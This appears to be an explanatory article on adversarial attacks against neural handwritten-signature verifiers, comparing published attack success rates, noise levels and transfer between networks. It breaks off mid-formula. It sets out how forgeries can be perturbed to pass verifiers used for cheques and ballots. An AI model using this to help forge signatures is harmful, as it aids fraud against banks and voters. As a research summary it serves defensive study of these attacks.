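# Adversarial and synthetic inputs against neural signature and handwriting verifiers: what machines accept and what people notice

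## How does a signature verifier decide, and what counts as fooling it?

Signature verification is the task of deciding whether a handwritten signature comes from the person whose name it bears. Banks check signatures on cheques, courts check them on disputed documents, and election officials check them on mail ballots before counting the votes. US states counted 46.8 million mail ballots in the 2024 election, a figure that *A Prototypical Signature Approach for Writer-Independent Offline Signature Verification* (de Moura, Sabourin and Cruz, 2026) cites in arguing for systems that scale to millions of people. Researchers have worked on automatic verification since at least the 1970s, and neural networks now dominate the field.

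A verifier is a system that accepts or rejects a signature, or a longer piece of handwriting, as the work of a claimed writer. It compares the submitted signature, called the questioned signature, with one or more reference signatures from the genuine writer. An attacker can alter the image of a signature, generate a new one by computer, or have a robot write one with a pen. Published success rates for such attacks range from 0% to almost 100%. Much of that variation comes from differences in the verifiers, the forgeries, and what the percentages measure.

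### Scans, pen recordings and kinds of forgery

An offline verifier works from a scan or photograph of a finished signature. An online verifier works from an electronic pad's recording of the pen's successive positions, usually with speed and pressure, as the person signs. Online systems generally do better because the recording preserves stroke order and timing (Dey, Dutta and colleagues, 2017, *SigNet*). But they need special hardware, and a cheque or paper contract provides only an image. An offline verifier therefore has to find traces of the movement in the ink, such as the limp or hesitant line that a forger often leaves when copying a shape carefully.

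Researchers classify forgeries by how much the forger tries to imitate the target's signature. A random forgery is another person's ordinary signature, presented under the target's name with no attempt at imitation. A skilled forgery is a deliberate imitation of the target's signature, whether or not the forger has any particular training. Some datasets also include simple forgeries, made by people who know the target's name but have not seen the signature.

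When training a verifier for a new customer, a bank can use its many genuine signatures from other customers as random forgeries, but it rarely has imitations of the new customer's signature. Many verifiers therefore train on random forgeries and then have to detect skilled ones.

### Hafemann's SigNet: one classifier for each person

A writer-dependent system has a separate classifier for each enrolled person, while a writer-independent system uses one classifier for everyone, including people who enrol after it was trained. Writer-dependent systems usually make fewer errors, but they require training and maintaining another model for each new customer.

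Hafemann, Sabourin and Oliveira (2017), in *Learning Features for Offline Handwritten Signature Verification using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, combined the two ideas. They first trained one network to name the writer of each signature image, using signatures from 531 people in the GPDS dataset. For an image X by writer y, the training penalty is −log P(y | X), which is small when the network assigns the correct writer a high probability and grows quickly as that probability falls.

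Once the network has learned to name those 531 people, the useful output comes from the layer just before the answer, which turns every image into a list of 2,048 numbers called an embedding. The final layer can only draw straight boundaries through the space of embeddings, so a network that names writers correctly must already have placed different writers in regions that such boundaries can separate. This arrangement was expected to carry over to people the network had never seen, and it largely did.

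For each new person they then trained a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two groups of points. One group held the person's own reference signatures and the other held genuine signatures by other people. In the simplest version the score of a questioned signature is

s(X) = w · φ(X) + b

where φ(X) is the embedding and w and b are the numbers learned for that person. The verifier accepts when the score exceeds a threshold. A second version (with a so-called RBF kernel) allows a curved boundary and usually does somewhat better.

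This procedure gives the network no examples of imitations, so the authors also built a variant, SigNet-F, that was trained with skilled forgeries of some people's signatures while learning its features. It improved results on GPDS, the source of those forgeries, but did worse than the plain version on a Brazilian dataset. The authors suspect that it had learned traits specific to the GPDS forgeries, such as the effects of a particular pen or particular instructions.

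### Dey's SigNet: a distance between two signatures

Dey and colleagues published a different network under the same name in the same year. Theirs is a Siamese network, which consists of two copies with shared weights. Each copy takes one signature and returns an embedding of 128 numbers. The verifier measures the straight-line (Euclidean) distance D between the two embeddings and accepts the pair when D is at or below a threshold.

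Training uses pairs, some with two genuine signatures by one person and others with a genuine signature and a forgery of it. The penalty for a pair is the contrastive loss:

L = α(1 − y)D² + βy · max(0, m − D)²

Here y is 0 for a genuine pair and 1 for a pair with a forgery, α and β are fixed weights, and m is a margin, set to 1 in the paper. Suppose both weights are 1. Two genuine signatures at distance 0.2 add 0.04 to the loss, so training pulls them slightly closer together. A genuine signature and a forgery at the same distance add 0.64, so training pushes them strongly apart. Once the forgery is more than 1 away, the pair adds nothing to the loss and training stops pushing them apart.

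Dey's SigNet is writer-independent because it doesn't need a separate classifier for each customer. To fool it, a forged image must land close enough to the embedding of a particular reference image, whereas a forgery against Hafemann's SigNet must land on the accepted side of a boundary drawn around one person's writing.

Both networks named SigNet became standard targets, so a claim that "SigNet" resisted or failed an attack means little unless the reader knows which one was tested. Hafemann's team attacked its own SigNet in 2019. Guo, Li and colleagues attacked Dey's in *A White-Box False Positive Adversarial Attack Method* (2023), and argued that attacks designed for classifiers work poorly against networks trained with contrastive loss.

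### Two errors and one threshold

A verifier's false acceptance rate is the share of non-genuine samples it accepts, and its false rejection rate is the share of genuine samples it rejects. Moving the threshold to lower one rate raises the other. The equal error rate (EER) is the value of both rates at the threshold where they are equal, and most papers use it because it summarizes a verifier's performance in one number.

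A false acceptance rate means little unless the kind of forgery is stated. With 12 reference signatures per person, SigNet-F with a curved-boundary classifier falsely accepted 3.53% of skilled forgeries on a 300-person part of GPDS, but only 0.02% of random ones.

The choice of threshold matters almost as much. In the same experiment, the EER was 3.74% with one threshold for everybody and 1.69% with a separate threshold for each person. The lower figure uses the threshold that worked best on each person's test signatures, including forgeries, which a bank could not know in advance. On the Brazilian data, Hafemann's plain SigNet had an EER of 2.01% with 30 references, but at the fixed threshold required there, it accepted 12.62% of skilled forgeries and rejected only 0.23% of genuine signatures. A real verifier runs at a chosen threshold, which may be far from the equal-error point.

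Four datasets recur in the experiments:

| Dataset | Writers | Genuine signatures per writer | Forgeries per writer | Script or origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEDAR | 55 | 24 | 24 | English; collected at Buffalo, New York |
| BHSig260 | 260 | 24 | 30 | 100 writers in Bengali, 160 in Hindi |
| GPDS | 881 | 24 | 30 | Latin script; often cut down to 160 or 300 writers |
| MCYT-75 | 75 | 15 | 15 | Scanned part of a database that also holds pen recordings |

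There is also GPDS Synthetic, a separate collection of computer-generated signers.

Results on CEDAR need particular care. Its forgeries are a mixture of random, simple and skilled ones, according to *A comprehensive study of sparse representation techniques for offline signature verification* (2018). Its genuine signatures also have grey backgrounds and its forgeries white ones, so a network can tell them apart without learning much about handwriting. Dey's SigNet scored 100% on CEDAR, and Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Diffusion Models for Handwritten Signature Verification via Ruin Reconstruction*, attribute that score and several other perfect ones to the background colour.

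### How accurate are current verifiers?

Zhang and colleagues present a new verifier, SigDiffuser, and compare it with earlier ones under demanding conditions. Each verifier gets one reference signature per person, applies the same threshold to everyone, and is tested on people who were not in its training data. The table gives equal error rates in percent. HanSig is a Chinese dataset and UTSig is a Persian one.

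| Verifier | BHSig260 Bengali | BHSig260 Hindi | HanSig | UTSig |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dey's SigNet (2017) | 13.89 | 15.36 | 33.07 | 47.08 |
| Hafemann's SigNet-F (2017) | 20.44 | 18.30 | 41.71 | 43.20 |
| HTCSigNet (2025) | 8.52 | 4.63 | 22.18 | 28.93 |
| SigDiffuser (2026) | 1.85 | 3.13 | 7.39 | 23.48 |

Progress since 2017 has been large but very uneven. Random guessing would give an EER of 50%, so both SigNets were nearly useless on the Persian signatures, and the newest system still gets almost a quarter of them wrong. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Hafemann's network, which was built to provide input to classifiers trained for each person, because the protocol doesn't allow that training.

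On CEDAR, with the backgrounds removed, SigDiffuser's EER was 6.92%, with a standard deviation of 5.88 points across test rounds. Each round tested only five writers, so one person with an easily imitated signature can change the result substantially. Several older methods have lower reported EERs on CEDAR.

Verifiers score better under easier test conditions. De Moura and colleagues tested six feature networks in a writer-independent setting, using the best threshold for each person. Equal error rates (EERs) were 1.29% to 3.18% on CEDAR, 2.68% to 9.63% on MCYT-75 and 4.02% to 7.65% on GPDS Synthetic. *SignatureGuard* (Balat, Mamdouh and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracies of 98.2% on an Arabic dataset and 98.4% on CEDAR, but signatures by the same people appear in both the training and test images. The paper acknowledges that this overstates performance in real use. In any case, accuracy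 at a fixed threshold is not comparable with an EER.

Online verifiers have similar error rates. *GAFSV-Net* (2026) has an EER for skilled forgeries of 2.97% on the BiosecurID collection of pen recordings and 5.57% on MCYT. For random forgeries, its EER is at most 3.78% on every collection tested.

All of these results come from verifiers trained and tested on the same kind of data. When Zhang and colleagues trained SigDiffuser on one dataset and tested it on another, its accuracy fell below 80% in 5 of 12 combinations. Dey's SigNet got exactly 50% when it was trained on the Bengali signatures and tested on CEDAR. A bank's verifier has to handle pens, scanners and scripts that its developers never sampled, so benchmark error rates are probably closer to a best case than to a typical one.

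### What an attack changes

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image computed to alter a network's decision. Attackers can compute one because a network's score usually varies smoothly with the brightness of each pixel. An attacker who can work out how each pixel's brightness affects the score can change many pixels slightly to move the score in the desired direction, and the small effects add up.

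A false-acceptance attack, which the papers call a "Type-II" or "false positive" attack, gets a forgery accepted. A false-rejection attack, which they call a "Type-I" or "true negative" attack, gets a genuine signature rejected. This might help someone who signs a cheque intending to disown it later. The main concern here is false acceptance.

How much the attacker knows about the verifier makes a great difference. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's inner workings, including its learned weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this knowledge and must either test inputs on the verifier itself or develop them on a substitute network. An attack transfers when an input made against one network also succeeds against another.

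*Characterizing and evaluating adversarial examples for Offline Handwritten Signature Verification* (Hafemann, Sabourin and Oliveira, 2019) describes cases between these extremes. An attacker may know the network that extracts the features but lack the classifier for the target person, or may have to train substitutes for both on other people's signatures. The paper also distinguishes access to signatures in general from access to the target's own, because each new customer is a new class that a substitute has not seen.

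Papers commonly measure the size of a perturbation by its root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared change across all pixels. On the usual brightness scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), an RMSE of 5 is a typical change of about 2% of the range. RMSE is a poor guide to what a person sees, though. Changing every pixel by 5 gives an RMSE of 5, but so does changing only one pixel in a hundred by 50. The first might look like a faint haze and the second like scattered specks. Guo and colleagues point out that signatures make the problem worse, because clean paper has no texture to hide a mark.

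### What is a success rate a percentage of?

Attack experiments usually start from forgeries that the verifier has rejected, since it already accepts the others. Guo and colleagues, for example, attack only pairs whose distance lies above the threshold. The success rate is therefore a share of rejected forgeries, not of all forgeries.

Take 100 skilled forgeries, of which a verifier accepts 7 with no help. An attack then succeeds on 20% of the remaining 93, which is between 18 and 19. Together with the original 7, about 26 of the 100 get through. In general, if f is the false acceptance rate before the attack and s the attack's success rate, the total share accepted is

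f + s(1 − f)

provided that the attacker leaves alone the forgeries that already pass. An attack with a success rate of 0% still leaves those 7 accepted.

The share of forgeries a verifier accepts without an attack can affect the total more than the attack does. Dey's SigNet had a false acceptance rate of 23.17% on the 300-person GPDS data, so an attack with the same 20% success rate on the forgeries it rejected would bring the total accepted to about 39 in 100. For SigNet-F, which accepts almost no random forgeries without an attack, the total would be 20 in 100.

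Hafemann and colleagues selected images even more strictly in their 2019 experiments, which compared four classifiers and attacked only images that all four had judged correctly. Two of the four used hand-designed features and were weak, with equal error rates between 16% and 28%. A forgery that even these two rejected was probably more obvious than most. The selection makes the comparison between the four fair, but the success rates may understate how often the attack would work on an ordinary rejected forgery.

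### The machine's verdict and the person's

Fooling the network is only half of a deception if a person also looks at the signature. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Person does not notice | Person notices |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine accepts** | The forgery passes both checks | The forgery passes unless someone looks |
| **Machine rejects** | The machine stops a forgery that a person would have missed | The forgery fails both checks |

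Which cells matter depends on the procedure. If a phone application accepts a photographed cheque and no employee sees it, the forger succeeds anywhere in the upper row. If staff review only the signatures that the machine rejects, the forger may also succeed in the lower left cell, because a reviewer may overrule a correct rejection.

A person may notice that someone has tampered with the image, because of specks, grey haze or broken edges around the strokes, or may notice that the writing is not the claimed writer's. Either can happen without the other. Hafemann and colleagues give the example of a random forgery with a perturbation added. Someone without a reference signature may see no sign of forgery, since it is a real signature by a real person. Beside a reference signature, the difference may be obvious, however faint the perturbation. Conversely, a skilled forgery with heavy noise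 has plausible handwriting in a suspicious image. A signature that a robot writes in ink has no altered pixels to find, so only the handwriting or the quality of the line can reveal the forgery.

An experiment on human detection has to specify what people were asked to look for and whether they had a reference, and it has to show them the same forgeries that the verifier accepted. Suppose a verifier accepts 26 of 100 forgeries, and people, in a separate test, miss 50 of the 100. The number that pass both checks could be anything from 0 to 26, so the estimate of 13 from multiplying the two rates may be far off. The number would be near 26 if the forgeries that fool the verifier are also the best imitations, and near 0 if they fool it through noise that anyone can see.

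## Can small changes to an image make a network accept a forgery?

An attacker who has a complete copy of a verifier can nearly always get it to accept a forgery. In 2019, Hafemann and colleagues attacked verifiers built on their own SigNet by altering pixels, and got about 95% of random forgeries and almost every skilled forgery accepted. When the attacker had to train a substitute network on other people's signatures, no random forgeries passed and at most 2.3% of skilled ones did. On this evidence, the effectiveness of an attack depends almost entirely on what the attacker knows, although *Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing* (2026) describes attacks on offline signature verification as effective without that qualification.

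### The verifiers and the test images

The study covered four verifiers, each with a separate classifier for every enrolled person. Two used embeddings from Hafemann's SigNet, and two used completed local binary patterns (CLBP), an older, hand-designed description of texture that involves no neural network. CLBP records which of each pixel's eight neighbours are lighter and which are darker, then counts how often each pattern occurs in the image, producing a list of 200 numbers. For each type of feature, one verifier had a straight (linear) boundary between genuine and forged signatures and the other had a curved one. Each classifier learned to distinguish five genuine signatures by its own person from five by each of the other enrolled people.

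The signatures came from MCYT-75, CEDAR, the 160-writer version of GPDS, and PUC-PR, a Brazilian dataset of 60 writers. In each dataset, half the writers served as enrolled customers and the other half as people whose signatures an attacker might have collected. For each customer, the researchers chose one genuine signature, one random forgery and one skilled forgery, all of which the four verifiers had judged correctly.

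That makes at most 174 images of each type: 80 from GPDS, 37 from MCYT, 30 from the Brazilian set and 27 from CEDAR. Each image therefore accounts for a little over half a percentage point, and GPDS for almost half of every average.

The threshold gave equal error rates on each dataset. At this threshold, the SigNet verifiers accepted between 5% and 12% of unaltered skilled forgeries. The success rates below exclude the forgeries already accepted.

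### Four ways to search for a change

The simplest of the four attacks changes the image in one step. It uses the gradient, a list of slopes that gives, for each pixel, how fast some quantity rises as the pixel's value increases. Here the quantity is the loss J, which is small when the verifier's verdict is correct and large when it is wrong. The altered image is

X̃ = X + ε · ∇J / ‖∇J‖₂

where X is the original image and ∇J is the gradient. Dividing the gradient by its own length, ‖∇J‖₂, leaves only a direction, and ε sets how far to move in that direction.

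Suppose an image had only two pixels, with slopes of 3 and 4. The gradient's length is 5, so a step of length 10 along it changes the pixels by 6 and 8, which raises J by about 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50. Changing only the steeper pixel by 10 would raise J by about 40. A signature image in this study had 33,000 pixels, so very small changes to each could add up to a large effect. But the slopes are correct only at the starting point. They change as the image changes, so a long step in the initial direction may fail to raise J.

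The second attack takes many small steps and recalculates the slopes at each one. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, framed it as a search for the change δ that minimizes

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(X + δ)

The first term is the size of the change. The second is a penalty that applies for as long as the network gives the wrong answer from the attacker's point of view. If the network has a raw score Z for each possible label, and the attacker wants label t, then

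f(X) = max( max Zᵢ(X) − Zₜ(X), −κ )

where the inner maximum runs over all labels other than t. The penalty is positive while another label outscores t, and it stops falling once t leads by the margin κ. A verifier has only two labels, genuine and forged, so for a false-acceptance attack f is in effect the amount by which the score falls short of the threshold.

The number c balances the two terms. If c is too small, the image hardly changes and the verifier still rejects the forgery, while too large a c adds more noise than the attack needs. The method therefore searches for the smallest c that changes the verdict, so its results include an estimate of the least noise needed as well as a success rate.

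Neither method works on CLBP, which records whether a neighbouring pixel is lighter or darker. That value changes abruptly, so the gradients are zero almost everywhere. The study therefore also included two attacks that don't use gradients.

Simulated annealing makes small random changes and keeps those that move the score in the right direction, with a penalty for adding too much noise. Early in the search it also keeps some changes that make the score worse, which helps it get out of dead ends. The decision-based attack needs even less information, only the verdict. It starts with a different image that already gets the desired verdict and gradually moves it towards the original, undoing any step that loses the verdict.

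### Rejection is easy and acceptance is hard

The table shows how often each of the four attacks succeeded when the attacker had full knowledge of the SigNet verifiers. Each cell gives the percentage for the linear classifier, then for the curved one.

| Attack | Genuine signature rejected | Random forgery accepted | Skilled forgery accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 99.4 / 98.2 | 1.1 / 0.6 | 28.9 / 19.7 |
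| Carlini-Wagner | 100 / 100 | 96.6 / 94.8 | 99.4 / 100 |
| Simulated annealing | 98.8 / 98.8 | 0 / 0 | 2.3 / 1.7 |
| Decision-based | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 3.5 / 1.7 |

Every method could get genuine signatures rejected, but only Carlini-Wagner could reliably get forgeries accepted, and that took much more noise. The average RMSE was about 1.4 for getting a genuine signature rejected, 3.2 to 3.6 for getting a skilled forgery accepted, and 6.1 to 6.6 for a random forgery.

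These averages combine datasets with very different results. Random forgeries needed an RMSE of only 3.4 to 4.1 on CEDAR but 7.8 to 8.5 on MCYT. Carlini-Wagner failed with random forgeries only on GPDS, in 6 of 80 cases with the linear classifier and 9 of 80 with the curved one. A failure means the search ended without finding an accepted image, though one may still have existed.

The one-step attack did poorly with forgeries because of both the length and the direction of its step. The study capped the length at the equivalent of an RMSE of about 5.5. The actual figures were closer to 4, probably because blank paper can't get any whiter, so the program had to discard many of the changes. Even Carlini-Wagner needed more than 6 on average for a random forgery, so the one-step attack usually had too little room to succeed, and its success rate of about 1% is little guide to how a longer step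 would do. Skilled forgeries are a fairer test, because the noise that Carlini-Wagner needed for them was within the cap. The one-step attack still failed on at least 70% of them, so there the problem was mostly the direction of the step.

The decision-based attack's 0% for random forgeries may be due to how the attack chose its starting image. Hafemann and colleagues used the version in Foolbox, a software library for testing networks. According to the library's manual, *Decision-based attacks*, the default is to blend random noise into the original image until the verdict changes. That works well for a genuine signature, since enough noise will get almost anything rejected, but noise is very unlikely to make a forgery pass for the target's signature. If Hafemann and colleagues kept the default, the attack probably never found a starting image for these forgeries, and another way of choosing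 one could have given a different result.

### Why the two directions differ

A false-rejection attack alters a genuine signature so that the verifier rejects it, and a false-acceptance attack alters a forgery so that the verifier accepts it. The accepted images are one person's signatures, while the rejected images include everyone else's signatures and every image that isn't a signature. Most changes to a genuine signature, if made large enough, therefore lead to rejection, but very few changes to a forgery lead to acceptance.

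The annealing results support this explanation. Annealing tries changes at random, so it does well only if helpful changes are common. It got nearly all the genuine signatures rejected, with an RMSE of 5.2 to 5.7, but no random forgeries accepted. Carlini-Wagner succeeded with forgeries at a similar noise level because it could calculate which changes would help. Skilled forgeries needed about half as much noise as random ones, presumably because they already resembled the genuine signatures.

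The curved classifier makes the asymmetry stronger. Its score is

s(X) = Σ αᵢ · exp(−γ ‖φ(X) − φᵢ‖) + b

where φ(X) is the list of features for the questioned signature, the φᵢ are the features of certain training signatures, and αᵢ, γ and b are fixed numbers. Each term shrinks towards zero as the questioned signature moves away from that training signature. An image far from all of them scores about b, and if b is below the threshold, the verifier rejects anything sufficiently strange.

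CLBP with a curved boundary seems to be an extreme case of this. Both gradient-free attacks got 100% of genuine signatures rejected and 0% of forgeries accepted. The decision-based attack needed an RMSE of only about 0.000000001 to get a genuine signature rejected. This is probably because the images had been cleaned so that all the background pixels were exactly equal, and even a tiny change makes some of them lighter or darker than their neighbours. The texture counts then change across the whole page and no longer resemble those of any reference signature.

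A linear classifier has no such fallback, so its score keeps rising as an image's features move in a favourable direction, however little they resemble those of a real signature. This may explain why CLBP with a linear boundary was much easier to fool. Annealing got 37% of random forgeries accepted, and the decision-based attack got 46% accepted. The results for skilled forgeries were almost the same. The average RMSE was about 0.4 for annealing and 1.1 for the decision-based attack. The hand-designed features were therefore not generally safer than the network.

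The choice of test images doesn't explain the asymmetry. All four verifiers had judged every image correctly, which probably made the forgeries harder than average to get accepted, but it should also have made the genuine signatures harder to get rejected.

### What happens when the attacker knows less

Hafemann and colleagues repeated the attacks with two less informed attackers. One had the exact SigNet network but not the target's classifier, so this attacker trained a substitute on other genuine signatures by the target and on signatures by people outside the system, then tried the altered images on the real verifier.

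The other attacker lacked the network too, and trained a substitute on signatures from people who were not in the real network's training data. This attacker was still well informed by practical standards, because the substitute had the same design and training procedure as the real network and the attacker had genuine signatures by the target.

The table compares all three levels of knowledge on the same target network. This network was trained on data from 264 people, while the one in the previous table was trained on data from 531, so the full-knowledge figures differ slightly. The percentages are again listed with the linear classifier first and the curved one second.

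| Goal and attack | Full knowledge | Has the network but not the classifier | Has neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine rejected, one-step | 100 / 100 | 95.4 / 97.7 | 60.3 / 64.4 |
| Genuine rejected, Carlini-Wagner | 100 / 100 | 78.2 / 85.6 | 6.9 / 9.2 |
| Random forgery accepted, one-step | 2.9 / 1.7 | 1.1 / 1.1 | 0 / 0 |
| Random forgery accepted, Carlini-Wagner | 98.9 / 96.0 | 42.5 / 68.4 | 0 / 0 |
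| Skilled forgery accepted, one-step | 40.8 / 34.5 | 29.3 / 27.6 | 2.3 / 1.7 |
| Skilled forgery accepted, Carlini-Wagner | 100 / 100 | 66.7 / 83.9 | 2.3 / 1.7 |

Keeping the classifier secret helps only moderately. An attacker who has the network could still get 43% to 68% of random forgeries and most skilled ones accepted. The attacker's own classifier has a decision boundary similar to the secret one's because both are trained to recognize the same person from the same embeddings.

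False-acceptance attacks almost completely failed when the attacker had no access to the network. Two networks trained on different people may both tell writers apart well but can respond quite differently to the same small pixel change, so a change that moves a forgery towards the target's signatures in one network's embeddings may not do so in the other's. The authors contrast this with earlier work on object recognition, in which attacks transferred well between networks trained on different images of the same classes. Here each writer is a class, so the two networks had no training classes in common.

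The 2.3% success rate represents 4 forgeries out of about 174. For Carlini-Wagner against the linear classifier, 3 of those 4 came from the Brazilian dataset and none from GPDS. The successful forgeries also had unusually low noise, and the authors suspect they were already close to the threshold. If a verifier accepts 7 in 100 skilled forgeries without an attack, an attack with this success rate adds about 2 more, so most of the accepted forgeries are just good imitations.

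The 0% success rate for random forgeries does not prove that transfer is impossible. If the true rate were 1.7%, a test of 174 images would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of producing no successes. The Carlini-Wagner attack also normally stops soon after the image crosses the decision boundary of the network under attack, so it can fail on a network with a slightly different boundary. Carlini and Wagner found that attacks with a larger margin could carry over from an ordinary network to one with a defence. The signature study used a small margin, and an attacker willing to add more noise might have done better.

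When the attacker had full knowledge of the network, both gradient attacks got every genuine signature rejected. Without access to the network, the one-step attack still succeeded more than 60% of the time and Carlini-Wagner less than 10%, so the one-step attack would better suit someone who wants to disown a cheque later. The one-step attack makes a bigger change, with an RMSE of about 4.2 against 1.3, and often pushes the signature well past the decision boundary, which seems to be why it works more often.

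### How much noise is that?

The images measured 150 by 220 pixels, or 33,000 in all, so an RMSE of 6.5 corresponds to a total change of

‖δ‖₂ = 6.5 × √33,000 ≈ 1,180

This total, known as the L2 distance, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Turning one pixel from white to black gives an L2 distance of 255, about the same as the attack on a genuine signature, which had an RMSE of 1.4 and an L2 distance of about 254. Turning 21 pixels from white to black gives about 1,170, nearly the same as the average attack on a random forgery. These comparisons are only of size, and blackening 21 pixels would probably not fool the verifier. The noise in the successful attacks was spread more widely, and the authors could see it in some of their images, especially in forgeries that the verifier had accepted.

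Hafemann and colleagues also compare their results with attacks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, but the comparison mixes two brightness scales. Citing Carlini and Wagner, they give the noise needed on ImageNet as an RMSE of 0.004, which would make signatures more than 1,000 times harder to attack. Carlini and Wagner state that they measure brightness from 0 to 1, while Hafemann and colleagues measure it from 0 to 255, so 0.004 on the first scale is about 1 on the second.

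The 0.004 may not be an RMSE, either. In Carlini and Wagner's ImageNet results, it is the largest change to any single value in the image, for attacks in which any wrong label counts as a success. It could also be an RMSE calculated from their hardest ImageNet test, in which the attack had to produce the label that the network ranked as least likely. The L2 distance there was 2.22 over 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 values, and 2.22 / √268,203 is about 0.004. In either case, it has to be multiplied by 255 before it can be compared with the signature results.

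The table puts the L2 results of both studies on the 0-to-255 scale. Each is an average for the Carlini-Wagner attack when the attacker has full knowledge of the network. MNIST is a collection of small images of handwritten digits.

| Target of the attack | L2 distance | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photograph, any wrong label | 82 | 0.16 |
| ImageNet photograph, randomly chosen wrong label | 245 | 0.47 |
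| ImageNet photograph, least likely label | 566 | 1.1 |
| MNIST digit, randomly chosen wrong label | 449 | 16 |
| Genuine signature, to be rejected | 245 to 254 | 1.4 |
| Skilled forgery, to be accepted | 580 to 658 | 3.2 to 3.6 |
| Random forgery, to be accepted | 1,103 to 1,190 | 6.1 to 6.6 |

A false-acceptance attack resembles an attack that has to produce one particular label. In those tests, random forgeries needed roughly 6 to 14 times as much noise as photographs by RMSE, but only about 2 to 5 times as much by L2 distance. The ratio is larger by RMSE because photographs have far more values to change, so the same L2 distance requires a smaller average change to each value.

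The digits needed an RMSE of 16, more than twice the figure for random forgeries, even though their L2 distance was lower, because the change was spread over only 784 pixels. So the evidence doesn't show that signature verifiers are unusually resistant to attack. Carlini and Wagner also warn against directly comparing results between different models. The asymmetry between rejection and acceptance is much better established, because the verifiers, image size and scale were the same for both.

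### From the computer to paper

In the experiments, a pixel's brightness could take any value between 0 and 255, including fractions. Ordinary image files store whole numbers, and rounding can spoil an attack. This is a minor problem for most of the attacks. Carlini and Wagner could repair a spoiled attack by adjusting individual pixels, and the false-rejection examples that Hafemann and colleagues print still work after rounding. But rounding would erase the change of a billionth of a brightness level that got CLBP to reject genuine signatures.

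A bigger limitation is that all the altered images went straight into the verifier as digital files. That is realistic if a bank lets customers submit a picture of a cheque and the attacker can alter the picture before the bank receives it. Even then, a verifier that cleans the background will remove some of the added noise, unless the attacker has allowed for the cleaning. The paper also describes, but doesn't test, an attack in which an insider alters the stored reference signatures so that they still look genuine to staff yet cause the system to accept someone else's signature.

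An attack on paper has to work after the image is printed and then scanned or photographed, which may shift or rotate it slightly. Researchers have fooled object classifiers with printed images, but this often takes more noise. A printer can also only add ink to a handwritten signature, not remove it. When Hafemann and colleagues allowed only added ink in some early experiments, they needed an RMSE about 50% higher. They don't give separate figures for forgeries and genuine signatures. If the same increase applies to random forgeries, the average RMSE would rise from about 6.5 to nearly 10, before allowing for any losses in printing and scanning.

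## Are networks that compare pairs of signatures harder to fool?

Networks that compare pairs of signatures don't seem to be harder to fool, although one set of results makes them look that way. In work presented at a 2024 conference, Guo and colleagues attacked Dey's SigNet with full knowledge of the network. Six standard attacks often got every genuine signature rejected but never got a forgery accepted. An attack the researchers then designed for this kind of network got 99.71% of forgeries accepted on CEDAR and 82.93% on the Bengali part of BHSig260, so the network can't be the only reason the standard attacks failed with forgeries. Their 0% success rate with forgeries also conflicts with the 95% to 100% that Carlini-Wagner, one of the six, achieved against Hafemann's SigNet.

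### The pairs under attack

Each false-acceptance test paired a genuine signature with a forgery of it that the verifier had rejected. The tests covered 1,380 pairs from CEDAR, where the verifier's distance threshold was 0.0314, and 9,433 pairs from the Bengali set, where it was 0.03.

The CEDAR test used 1,380 forged pairs, which is exactly 5 × 276. Dey and colleagues trained on 50 of the 55 CEDAR writers and tested on the other five, drawing 276 forged pairs for each. Guo and colleagues followed the same procedure, so all the CEDAR percentages seem to come from five people. The success rate of 99.71% is 1,376 of the 1,380 pairs, but the pairs are far from independent because the five writers have only 120 forgeries between them, and each forgery appears in an average of 11.5 pairs.

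CEDAR's grey and white backgrounds are another problem, because Dey's procedure doesn't remove them. Some of the forgeries may have passed because the attack made their white backgrounds slightly grey, like those of genuine images. This might also explain part of the gap between the CEDAR and Bengali results.

On the Bengali set, Dey's procedure gives 50 test writers and 13,800 forged pairs. If Guo and colleagues used the same division, the verifier had rejected only 68% of the forgeries and accepted the other 32% without any attack. The total share accepted after the attack would then be

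0.32 + 0.83 × 0.68 ≈ 0.88

This is uncertain, because Guo and colleagues give the number of Bengali writers as 160, which is the size of the Hindi set. Dey and colleagues had a false acceptance rate of about 14% on the Bengali signatures, but they chose the threshold that worked best on the test pairs. Guo and colleagues set their threshold using the training writers, as a bank would have to, and it may not have worked well for the new writers.

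The table gives selected results, in percent. PGD (projected gradient descent) and MIM (the momentum iterative method) work in many small steps, as Carlini-Wagner does. The limit is the largest change allowed to any pixel, as a share of the brightness range.

| Attack | CEDAR: genuine rejected | CEDAR: forgery accepted | Bengali: genuine rejected | Bengali: forgery accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
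| One-step, limit 5% | 100 | 0 | 81.44 | 0 |
| PGD, limit 5% | 0.07 | 0 | 68.42 | 0 |
| PGD, limit 30% | 44.57 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| MIM, limit 5% | 0 | 0 | 86.81 | 0 |
| Carlini-Wagner, better setting | 100 | 0 | 96.20 | 0 |
| New attack without style transfer | not tested | 92.32 | not tested | 65.02 |
| New attack | not tested | 99.71 | not tested | 82.93 |

### How the new attack works

The attack starts with the forged image and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to reduce a penalty, while the network stays fixed. The penalty has four parts, each with its own weight.

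The first part concerns the distance D between the embeddings of the forgery and the genuine signature. It equals

D / τ if D > τ, and 0 otherwise

where τ is the verifier's threshold. With a threshold of 0.03, a forgery at distance 0.3 has a penalty of 10, and one at 0.06 has a penalty of 2. Once the forgery is close enough for the verifier to accept it, this part disappears and only the other three still affect the image.

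The second part keeps the image close to the original forgery. It adds up the absolute changes to all the pixels, so changing one pixel by 100 adds the same penalty as changing 100 pixels by 1. With squared changes, as in Carlini-Wagner, the single large change would add 100 times the penalty of the 100 small ones. The new attack can therefore more easily concentrate its changes in a few places and leave most of the paper unchanged.

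The third part is the style penalty, borrowed from a technique that repaints a photograph in the manner of a particular painting. Inside the network, each layer produces a set of maps that show where certain visual patterns occur in the image. For every two maps i and j, the attack calculates

Gᵢⱼ = average over all positions k of Fᵢₖ · Fⱼₖ

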